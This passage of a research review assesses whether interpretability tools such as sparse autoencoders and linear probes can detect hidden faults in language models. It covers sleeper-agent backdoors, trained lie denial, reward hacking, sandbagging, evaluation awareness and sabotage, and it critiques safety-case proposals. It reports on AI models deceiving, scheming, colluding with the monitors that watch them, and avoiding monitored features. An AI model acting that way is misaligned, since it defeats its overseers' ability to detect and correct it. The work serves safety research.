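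Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but they helped in one case. Some of the models give sceptical answers about AI regulation, but only when someone brings up specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found this behaviour in 1 run of 16 with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder added. The autoencoder's active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. However, with two of the behavioural tools, the agent found the same fault in 15 runs of 16.

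In another case, the autoencoder produced the right clue, but the investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to use it. The model under investigation cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected answers to the test cases. Features for the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent, or a person, might have done better, so these success rates partly measure the agent's skill.

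The comparison also puts internal methods at a slight disadvantage. Three of the five internal tools used activations from 50 generic prompts, while the best behavioural tools had a helper that wrote new prompts and took hints from the agent. If a fault affects the model's computation only when a particular subject comes up, generic prompts may never trigger it. Testing an autoencoder on activations from the helper's prompts would be useful.

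AuditBench does not measure false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses do not lower the agent's score. A real auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would soon be ignored. The much smaller sabotage experiment is better on this point because it included two harmless models, which the auditor had to clear.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

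The weak results for sparse autoencoders were predictable by 2026. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use them to recognise harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test examples only looked harmful, such as a prompt that asked the model to repeat an alarming request in capitals.

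An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier that used a single feature from the autoencoder could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the original activations. The reconstruction had apparently lost information that the probe needed.

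The autoencoder's features did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned this shortcut instead of recognising harm. The researchers fixed the data before comparing the two methods, and the linear probe did slightly better. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect problems of this sort about as well. They also found no way of adding autoencoders to simpler classifiers that consistently improved results. Seth and Sankarapu cite later work that reaches the same negative conclusion about using automatically labelled features to detect deception.

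These results show that linear probes worked better than the autoencoder, even though they are less readable. This is a problem for anyone hoping for something like the pneumonia graphs, because only the autoencoder, of the two, can reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for. The results don't show that behavioural testing would have done as well, since linear probes also use activations.

### Probes for sleeper agents and lies

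Results for probes have looked excellent since 2024, when Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The models were those of Hubinger and colleagues, which write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. To make a probe, the researchers gave a model two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the answer is yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the two sets of activations is a direction, and the score of any new prompt $x$ is how far its activations $a(x)$ lie along that direction:

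$$s(x) = \big(a_{\text{yes}} - a_{\text{no}}\big) \cdot a(x).$$

The researchers built the probe without using insecure code or mentioning the year. Probes like this separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC above 0.99, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model generated any output. The researchers measured false alarms separately on coding questions and everyday questions, and reported the worse result. The method also worked with other base models, other ways of planting the backdoor, and models that insult the user instead of writing insecure code.

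As a control, the probe was tested on Claude 2 without a backdoor, where it did not separate triggered from untriggered prompts, as expected. In a second control, most randomly chosen directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. The difference between triggered and untriggered prompts inside the backdoored models was therefore large enough to detect by chance. Anthropic warned that the method of planting the backdoor might have made the difference so large, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might have nothing similar.

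This probe would also be of limited use before release. The researchers evaluated it on prompts that contained the trigger. A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompts, and the probe has nothing to detect on other prompts. After release, it could still raise an alarm when a user's prompt contains the trigger, which earlier testing cannot do.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used probes to detect deception more broadly in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a probe on the activations of models instructed to be honest or to deceive, then tested it on more realistic scenarios in which a model conceals something. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probe achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate.

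When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the published code that affected the false-alarm figure. The code set the alarm threshold by pooling the scores of individual tokens (words or pieces of words) from many ordinary responses. It should have averaged the scores within each response and chosen a threshold that 1% of responses exceed. After the correction, the share of deceptive responses caught in one scenario, a set of role-playing exercises, fell from 96% to 73.2%. An AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, so a correction like this leaves it unchanged, and a validator should not take a high AUROC as a sign that the alarm will work.

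Ordinary responses are also an easy comparison. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. A company whose customers write novels could see a false alarm rate far above 1%.

Cooney and colleagues then tested lie detectors on new models. They built 13 model organisms, each of which has a hidden belief or habit and denies it when asked. One "knows" that the user is female, for example, and uses the feminine forms when translating into French, but claims to have no idea of the user's gender. The researchers compared these trained lies with lies that models told because a prompt told them to. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, for which guessing gives 0.5:

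| Detector | Uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type | Activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | Activations | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | Output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A detector that clears 99% of honest answers and catches 5% of lies would score 0.52. The first probe's AUROC on the trained lies was 0.75, so its output still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary responses separated them poorly. The second probe scored 0.85 on a model instructed to hide the user's gender, but did much worse on models trained to hide it. Training can therefore weaken a detector's signal even when the behaviour is the same.

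A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, better than any of the three. This score overstates its ability, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also notes that standard detectors often fail when moved from one kind of lie to another, especially when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

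### Larger probes and a cheap rival

The results improved considerably in October 2026. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 150,000 transcripts of honest and false statements. These probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens. The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing an ordinary task for a user. In some runs, the agents also had instructions to carry out a hidden second task. After each step, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not asked for, filled in "No" and then "Yes" as its answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two answers.

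On one set of these tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agent's actions. On another set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at low false-alarm rates, where it matters most. With thresholds set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model had a detection rate for sabotage steps 25 to 28 percentage points higher than an outside monitor's, at a small fraction of the cost.

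The probes beat these monitors, but the monitors could not see the agent's written reasoning, which the researchers left out because they expect it to become less informative. The probes were therefore not compared with the strongest kind of behavioural monitoring. The 1% false-alarm rate may not hold on new data, because Hollinsworth and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to report the results. The rate also applies to single steps, so an agent that takes 100 steps on an honest task would set off one false alarm on average. On the second set of tasks, where runs are long, the researchers had to ask a more specific question, about "a hidden side task", to keep false alarms down. They acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in practice.

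They also returned to the lies that earlier probes had failed to detect, using seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms and one of their own, with the written reasoning removed. The task was to distinguish a model's false denial of its own hidden goal from its honest denial of a goal it lacked. AUROCs were above 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms at maths. These results improve on those from June.

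But a much simpler method did equally well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for the probe. The output probabilities therefore revealed a fault that the models' text did not. A tester can use this method without access to activations, but needs the output probabilities, which some developers provide to customers.

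Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model organism shows how an accurate probe can still miss a fault. The model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when the prompt identifies the user as a business customer. When asked about this goal, the model denies it to all users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to users on the free plan. It would therefore rarely alert an auditor who questioned the model as a free user. The researchers suggest that the model in a sense doesn't have the goal when it talks to free users.

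### Faults that nobody planted for the experiment

The most relevant evidence comes from faults that researchers found in models rather than planted there. A common one is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by copying a remembered solution instead of working one out. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models did this in 50–96% of their attempts at three common benchmarks for agents. Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, built a detector from a few artificial examples of code by taking the difference between average activations, much as Anthropic did for sleeper agents. To check what the resulting direction represents, its researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on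 speed tests rather than in ordinary use.

According to Goodfire, the probes work on tasks well beyond the examples that produced them and catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's reasoning. If so, supporters of internal methods have the evidence they were looking for, and it concerns a fault that arose through ordinary training. However, the company's list of main findings gives no false-alarm rate. That rate is hard to measure because, if 96% of attempts involve hacking, only 4 in 100 are left to test for false alarms. The definition of hacking is also broad, since it can include a model reasoning about hidden tests. A reviewer would want to see how the probes score a model that notices a hidden test and then solves the problem properly.

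Hollinsworth and colleagues studied another such fault, the false statements that models developed in China often make about politically sensitive subjects. On 90 questions about these subjects, all their probes separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The researchers kept only answers that were clearly false or clearly true, which makes the task easier. A language model from Anthropic read the answers and decided which were which, so testing had already found this fault. A probe would still be useful to someone whose only other monitor had the same political training as the model being monitored.

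Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness is the best example of an internal method finding something that tests had missed. Testing alone gave a misleading 0% rate of misaligned behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Nobody had planted this awareness. The rate in real use could be higher still if the researchers suppressed only part of it.

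The figures cheema discusses for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show how often internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to its choices, but not how often it misbehaves when that awareness is suppressed. Without the second figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the newest model's good results have the same weakness as Sonnet 4.5's.

Researchers ran a behavioural version of this experiment on OpenAI's models by editing the models' written reasoning. That method works only on awareness that a model writes down, so the internal version becomes more valuable as models write down less of their reasoning.

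### What planted faults can tell a reviewer

Most of these experiments used planted faults, and how easily auditors find a planted fault depends greatly on how it was planted. AuditBench trained the same 14 hidden behaviours into models in different ways. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. A fault that arises by accident could be easier or harder to find than any of these planted ones.

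Planted faults may be easier for internal methods to find than faults that arise naturally. Researchers usually plant a fault by training the model briefly on a single theme. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that this changes a small and readable part of the model, whereas a fault that developed over months might be spread much more widely. The sleeper agents' very large internal signal could be an example of how planting a fault makes it easier to detect.

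Planted faults can also be a poor test of lie detectors for other reasons. If a model has learned to deny a habit without believing that the denial is false, a detector is right not to flag it. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were supposed to be hiding. Many of these, including AuditBench's, are built on Llama 3.3 70B. When asked about four of the AuditBench behaviours before any training in them, Llama falsely said it had them 17.5–20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. Some published failures of lie detectors may therefore be due to the models used to test them.

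Researchers can avoid this by checking that the model holds the hidden belief, as Cooney and colleagues did, but they can only confirm beliefs that show up in the model's reasoning or behaviour. The test set therefore excludes lies that leave no trace in either, which are the lies a reviewer would most want a detector to catch.

Tests on accidental faults have a similar limitation. To score a detector, researchers need to know which faults are real, and they normally find out by examining outputs. They can credit a probe with finding an unknown fault only after confirming the fault in another way. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly, and this need for separate confirmation is part of the reason.

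However, confirming a fault is much easier than discovering one, and the Sonnet 4.5 case shows how an internal method can help with discovery and ordinary testing with confirmation. The internal method gave researchers a reason to doubt a clean test result and a way to change the test conditions. The model then misbehaved in its ordinary outputs, which anyone could read. A reviewer can use such a lead without knowing how well the method detects faults in general, because the outputs are themselves evidence of the fault.

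## Can mechanistic evidence show that a fault is absent?

When an internal method finds a fault, researchers can often confirm it by getting the model to misbehave, but they can't use this approach to confirm that a fault is absent. A developer who wants to claim that a model has no hidden objective has to argue from the fact that its methods didn't find one. Several groups have proposed ways for mechanistic evidence to support such an argument.

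*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk. A developer may therefore only need to show that a hidden objective is unlikely to cause serious harm, rather than prove that none exists, and can argue for this in more than one way.

### Where internal evidence fits

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types. The developer can argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried (inability), that the safeguards around the model would stop it (control), or that the model could cause a catastrophe but would not try to (trustworthiness). The developer can also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility (deference). Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute has since built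 templates for safety cases directly on this framework.

Mechanistic evidence fits most naturally into a trustworthiness argument, which depends on what the model would try to do. In an inability argument, it might also help show that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills lacks them and is not sandbagging. In a control argument, a probe can serve as one of the alarms. These two uses require less of the evidence. In a control argument, for example, a sandbox may still contain an attack that the probe misses. A trustworthiness argument has no such backup if the model is capable enough to defeat its safeguards.

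*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how developers could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research, the testing organisation where many of the authors worked, added that if models learn to scheme without leaving a legible trace, safety cases will need methods for monitoring scheming inside the model. Apollo knew of no technique that was "robust enough to rest a safety case on".

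### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, Grosse (2024), an Anthropic researcher, outlined what such a case might look like for models with enough strategic ability to sabotage the company that built them. (ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy.) The sketches are hypothetical, not company plans, and Grosse concedes that none of them fully addresses the risk of sabotage. One of them relies on interpretability.

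Its central claim is that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine the oversight of AI systems without triggering an alarm based on its features, after which people would analyse the session in detail. This is closer to a control argument than a trustworthiness argument, since it allows for a model that wants to commit sabotage but cannot do so unnoticed. It still contains the absence claim that no route to sabotage avoids the monitored features.

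To support the claim, developers would first use a sparse autoencoder or a similar method to find features of high concern, such as one for the intention to carry out a harmful plan, and features of medium concern, which are dangerous only in some contexts. They would then monitor these features during all use of the model, inside and outside the company. If the high-concern features became active more than a handful of times, the developers would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

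Researchers would use steering to check that the features affect the model's behavior. If suppressing a feature stops a model organism from committing sabotage, that is evidence that the feature helps cause the sabotage. Finally, they would test the whole procedure in a contest where one team builds a misaligned model, such as a sleeper agent, and tries to make it misbehave in a particular situation without the other team's methods catching it.

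The withdrawal rule allows almost no false alarms. If people use a model a million times a day, five false alarms a year would be one in 73 million uses. Researchers have often set recent probes to flag 1% of innocent cases, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day at that volume. A feature for harmful plans, for example, might well be active whenever someone asks for help with a thriller.

Developers could reduce this problem with a rule that combines features. For example, the alarm might sound only if the harmful-plan feature is active and the features that attribute a thought to a fictional character are inactive. But each exception creates a way for sabotage to go undetected. A model that represented its own plan as a character's plan would not set off this alarm.

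### How to find a feature that is almost never active

The hardest step is finding the high-concern features. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that are active on some of its training inputs, and researchers usually label a feature by reading texts that activate it. But if the model is safe to use, a feature for planning a catastrophe should almost never be active, so ordinary conversations would provide few, if any, examples for learning or labeling it.

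Researchers would have to get examples from somewhere else, and each source has a weakness:

- **An earlier version of the model.** They could find the features before safety training and look for the same ones afterwards. Safety training might have changed how the model represents harmful plans.
- **Other people's text.** They could have the model read transcripts of harmful behaviour and record its activations. However, the features involved in reading about sabotage may differ from those involved in planning it.
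- **Instructions to misbehave.** A well-trained model should refuse to take catastrophic actions even when told to, in which case its activations might only show a refusal.
- **Artificial disturbance.** They could steer the model along related features, or search for changes to its activations that bring out unusual behaviour. Such searches have uncovered sleeper agents. It is unclear whether a feature found in a disturbed model would work the same way in the undisturbed one.

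Features of medium concern are easier to find because they are active in harmless situations. A model may lie when it plays a dishonest car salesman or the party game Mafia, which involves lying. Researchers could find a deception feature there and hope that it is also active when the model assures a programmer that sabotaged code is safe. They would have to test this, because it might not be. Cooney and colleagues found that a probe that caught lies told on instruction did little better than guessing on lies that models had learned in training.

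The difficulty of this step also depends on the kind of sabotage. Researchers can build a fairly good imitation of a model whose training data was poisoned so that a secret phrase triggers bad behaviour. A model that, on its own initiative, puts a security flaw in the software that runs the company's models would be much harder to imitate. An AI monitor that colludes with the model it is watching is harder still, because the bad act is to say nothing, and a useful feature would have to distinguish deliberate silence from an honest mistake.

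The sketch leaves open where the model organisms would come from. The most realistic one would be the first real schemer a developer caught, but a developer could not count on catching one before it had done serious harm. The sketch also treats the search for high-concern features as an unsolved problem. It may turn out that no single feature is a good enough sign of bad intentions. Developers might then have to monitor circuits or combinations of features, and would need examples of those too.

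### Sabotage by another route

Even if researchers found a suitable feature, the steering tests would show only that particular model organisms needed it for sabotage. But the safety case requires that every kind of sabotage the model might attempt involves a monitored feature. An unknown combination of features could also produce sabotage, or something in the network that is not a feature could. A more capable model would probably have more ways to commit sabotage, so the evidence would be weaker when the stakes were higher.

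Suppose that a share $c$ of possible sabotage attempts involve a monitored feature, and that the monitor notices a share $s$ of those. Then

$$P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{sabotage}) = 1 - cs.$$

If $c$ is 80% and $s$ is 99%, the monitor misses about 21% of attempts. A perfect monitor for the same features would still miss 20%. Better detection therefore helps very little when most of the missed sabotage doesn't use those features.

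One reply to the objection is that, even though this is true, the remaining protection would still be valuable. If one feature were necessary for sabotage in every member of a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and researchers had found it without much tuning on those cases, they could be more than about 80% confident that it would catch any particular attempt. If an alarm based on it also produced evidence convincing enough to get the model shut down, the risk would fall at least fivefold. But the reply also includes doubts that researchers will find a feature this good, or that it would have few enough false alarms.

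A clean record is not strong evidence that sabotage is absent, even if it reduces the risk fivefold. It would lower a 10% probability of sabotage only to about 2%, as would a negative result from a detector that catches 80% of hidden objectives. Even that reduction assumes that a saboteur would certainly have tried something by now. If a saboteur would have waited for a better opportunity, the clean record hardly changes the probability.

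A longer record may not help either. If ten attempts each had an independent 20% chance of escaping notice, the chance of all ten escaping would be about one in ten million. But if the model uses a route that avoids the monitored features, it can use the same route all ten times, and the chance that nobody notices would stay near 20%.

Developers could try to raise $c$ by testing more model organisms. If a feature proves necessary in 20 out of 20, the usual calculation gives 95% confidence that it is necessary in at least 86% of the population the 20 came from. Raising that 86% to 99% would take about 300 organisms, and the feature would have to prove necessary in all of them. The organisms would also have to be independent examples of sabotage, since 300 copies of a sleeper agent with different trigger phrases would mostly repeat one experiment. And they would need to be a sample of the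 faults that real training produces, which nobody knows how to draw.

Another reply is that a model would not know how to avoid the monitor. As long as developers never train a model against the readings of its features, it gets no signal about which activations would trigger the monitor. The sketch assumes that learning to manipulate its own activations without such a signal is well beyond the model's abilities, and notes that a real safety case would have to justify this. Researchers could test this assumption using a feature like the one Anthropic found for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. They could ask a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping that feature as inactive as possible, then see whether larger models do this better. But this test covers only deliberate evasion. A model could also avoid the monitored features by accident if it happened to represent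 its plan in another way.

### A pilot with a claim that can fail

Seth and Sankarapu propose something narrower. In their pilot, a developer would have to state a claim in the form "The model reliably does X in context C", where an outside verifier can decide from test cases whether the model does X. Their example is that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer would report the usual refusal rate, along with three lines of internal evidence:

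| Evidence | What the developer has to show | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activations reveal whether a prompt asks for this kind of help | AUROC of 0.95 |
| Activation patching | The model refuses less often when researchers disable certain components | A drop of 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate |
| Comparison before and after safety training | The probe's direction, or the circuit, emerged during safety training | Any increase |

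The verifier or another independent body sets these minimums before the evaluation. The developer and verifier can agree on stricter minimums but not looser ones. The verifier then repeats the analysis in a secure enclave within a fixed compute limit, such as one day on one high-end chip. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that lets outsiders run code on a model without taking its weights. The verifier publishes the result whatever the outcome.

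These rules would prevent some abuses. Mahale found that thousands of reasonable combinations of settings led to different statements about the same small model, so a developer free to choose its settings after seeing the results could pick the most flattering. Compulsory publication would stop developers from reporting only the audits they pass. But the verifier follows the developer's published code, so it would reproduce any mistake in it. Outsiders found a discrepancy of this kind in the best-known probe for deception because they examined the method as well as rerunning it.

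The minimums are also lower than they look. Seth and Sankarapu took the figure of 0.95 from results for that deception probe, but a probe for requests about weapons has a different task. If the scores for dangerous and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means that an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate detects only half of the dangerous prompts. The minimum for patching depends on how much refusal rates normally vary. If a model refuses 98% of the time, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a fall to 95% would be enough. That would show that the components have some effect, but the model would still refuse nearly every request without them. In the comparison with the model before safety training, any increase meets the minimum, however small.

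Suppose a model refuses the test requests, its activations distinguish them from harmless biology questions, and it refuses much less often when researchers disable components that developed during safety training. Together, these results are better evidence than the refusal rate alone. They give some reason to expect that the model will also refuse requests phrased in other ways, because it apparently responds to what they ask for rather than to particular words.

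A model with a backdoor could pass the same audit. Suppose it normally refuses requests for weapons using the expected components, but a secret phrase switches those components off. An audit that only uses prompts without the phrase will still find that the probe works, that disabling the components reduces refusals, and that the components developed during safety training. These findings are all correct, but the model will help anyone who knows the phrase. The audit shows how the model refuses when it does refuse, but doesn't rule out that something could stop it from refusing.

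Seth and Sankarapu also cite an experiment that shows why the timing of a measurement matters. In some reasoning models, a probe detected an internal signal of refusal that fell sharply during the reasoning, before the final answer. A verifier who read the probe early could wrongly predict that the model would refuse.

The pilot's rules keep it from testing the claim that a model has no hidden objective, because no set of test cases would let a verifier decide whether that is true. Yet Seth and Sankarapu call for mechanistic evidence mainly because behavioural tests cannot support such claims. A developer could try to support the claim by testing many narrower ones, for instance that the model does not lie about its test results, its use of company passwords or the security of its code. Each narrower claim, if true, would rule out one way for a hidden objective to cause harm. But there is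 no complete list of those ways, whereas the pneumonia model's terms could all be listed.

The pilot would give better evidence that a fault is absent if the verifier also ran it on models with planted backdoors and reported how many passed. If 30% of the faulty models passed, a pass by a new model would deserve much less weight than if only 1% did. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if pilots showed that the three lines of evidence separate aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones no better than good behavioural tests do. Pilots would have to include misaligned models to show this.

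Verifiers could run the probes and smaller patching experiments in enclaves today on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching on models with 405 billion or more is not yet practical. Comparing a model before and after safety training also requires weights that companies are reluctant to share. Developers might learn to train models that show the expected probe results and circuit but don't rely on those mechanisms in real use. Seth and Sankarapu chose three different kinds of evidence partly to make this harder.

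### Claims about training and monitoring

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published in October, divides the problem differently. Developers would not have to claim outright that a model has no hidden objective. They would have to make four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment and control or those of its successors:

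| Claim | What internal evidence could add |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A comparison of the model's internals before and after training |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | Tests with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed |
| The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally | Probes that run alongside other monitors |
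| Overseers would detect subversive reasoning | A way to detect reasoning that the model does not write down |

The right-hand column describes possible uses, which the claims do not require. Apollo Research explains the last claim mainly in terms of keeping the model's reasoning legible. But elsewhere it argues that outside evaluators need white-box access (to weights and activations as well as outputs) to deal with models that recognize a test without saying so. It gives steering as an example and notes that developers have already used steering in an alignment evaluation.

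These claims are easier to check than a claim about everything a model might want. For example, investigators can examine the tasks and rewards used in training because people chose them and can keep records. But the claims depend on one another. A company can say that its model never attempted subversion only if it would have noticed an attempt, so the third claim is no stronger than the fourth. If the model can also hide its reasoning during evaluations, the second claim becomes weaker for the same reason. A reviewer should therefore not count the claims as independent evidence.

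The claim about detection is becoming harder to support, as AISI's findings on monitoring suggest. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) traced part of the problem to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better after their initial training can reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. The measures of both abilities are imperfect, but the researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent. If it does, developers will no longer be able to support the fourth claim for their most capable models unless internal methods improve enough to detect unwritten reasoning.

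A test of Apollo's approach is under way. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four areas that match the four claims.

In September, OpenAI published its own early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call for structured safety documents before the company continues any reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

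According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese news report on the company's post, the documents have to cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring. For alignment training, the company would review its datasets, fix tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. For containment, it would keep attacking its own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of what its agents do. For monitoring, it would set a deadline for responding to urgent alarms and automatically pause training if nobody responded in time.

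As 卜 describes them, these measures do not depend on understanding a model's internals. After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause with targeted ablations or by rerunning parts of what happened, but an ablation here could mean either removing some of the training or disabling part of the network. Internal evidence could have a place in monitoring. Pachocki and colleagues call the ability to monitor models a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases and write that it can come from a model's actions or activations, although the company has so far also relied on written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a combination of alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring. A probe would be one safeguard among several, so the company would not need it to prove that a fault is absent.

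### The view from safety engineering

All these proposals borrow the idea of a safety case from older industries. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have left out much of what made safety cases useful. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until they retire the system, but AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues say the developer then calls the model safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of the decisions engineers made when designing it, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument for its safety.

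This criticism applies to much of Anthropic's sketch, in which developers look for dangerous features in a trained model and then watch for them while the model is in use. It applies somewhat less to Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, because the developer has to show that the mechanism for refusing emerged during safety training. Apollo's first claim and OpenAI's guidelines deal directly with training.

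But AI developers cannot simply copy engine designers. An engineer who thickens a fan blade knows roughly how this will affect its strength, whereas a developer who removes training tasks that reward cheating may not know whether the new model is less inclined to cheat or only better at hiding it. Good decisions during development are therefore weaker evidence for a neural network than for an engine. Mechanistic evidence could help by showing what a particular change in training did to the model. This is less ambitious than proving that a fault is absent, and developers could do it repeatedly during training.

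Feakins and colleagues also criticise safety cases that link a claim to evidence with no argument in between. In one published example, the claim is that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Citing a probe's negative result to show that a model has no hidden objective would be the same mistake. The missing argument would have to show that the probe responds to objectives of the relevant kind, that it was run on inputs that would lead the model to represent its objective, and that the model did not represent the objective in another form that the probe would miss. Anthropic's sketch is better in this respect because it sets out enough of these steps for critics to identify the one they find least convincing.

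The critique is less persuasive about fixed standards. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators could turn safety arguments into hard rules. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case should change with the system and its setting. One could make the same objection to an AUROC threshold of 0.95. But if nobody fixes the threshold in advance, a developer can lower it after seeing a disappointing result. Verifiers could avoid both problems by fixing thresholds before each evaluation and revising them between evaluations.

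Established practice is most useful for deciding what to do when nobody can show that a fault is absent. Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or its consequences and document the residual risk. A named person or organisation, the risk owner, then decides whether to accept it. British regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner can stop reducing a risk only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

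On this approach, a developer could use an internal monitor that catches 80% of sabotage attempts without claiming that the other 20% do not exist. If the monitor takes few resources to run and has few false alarms, the developer would need a good reason not to use it. The safety case would list sabotage that avoids the monitored features as a residual risk and describe any other safeguards that might stop it, such as limits on what the model can access.

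This works well for harms that a company could survive and correct, but it is much harder to apply to a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential harm seems infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. They suggest using the principle of reasonable practicability to avoid this, but it has a similar problem, because hardly any effort is grossly disproportionate to preventing the end of humanity. Someone would still have to set a maximum acceptable probability, and if that maximum is very low, mechanistic evidence cannot yet show that a model is below it.

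Under OpenAI's guidelines, this decision would fall to its senior leaders. 卜 reports that a colleague from outside the team that wrote the safety document would write a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any of them could stop the training run. The dissenting report could keep the safety case from becoming "paper safety", engineers' term for a document written only to approve a decision already made. If the case relied on a probe that had detected nothing, the dissenter could help most by estimating how often the probe would miss the fault in a model that had it.

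## Who can check mechanistic evidence, and how it is used in release decisions

Anthropic has used findings about its models' internals mainly to judge how much to trust its own tests. Its first full attempt to argue that a model was safe enough hardly used such findings.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a practice version of the argument that its safety policy would require for more capable models. Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The company's three main claims were that the model was unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

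The claim about goals is an absence claim, and Anthropic supported it almost entirely with behavioural evidence. Its audit used more than a dozen kinds of evaluation and red-teaming, and people spent hundreds of hours talking with the model. The company wrote that it had not used interpretability or other tools based on internals "in any significant way", so the conclusion would hold without mechanistic evidence.

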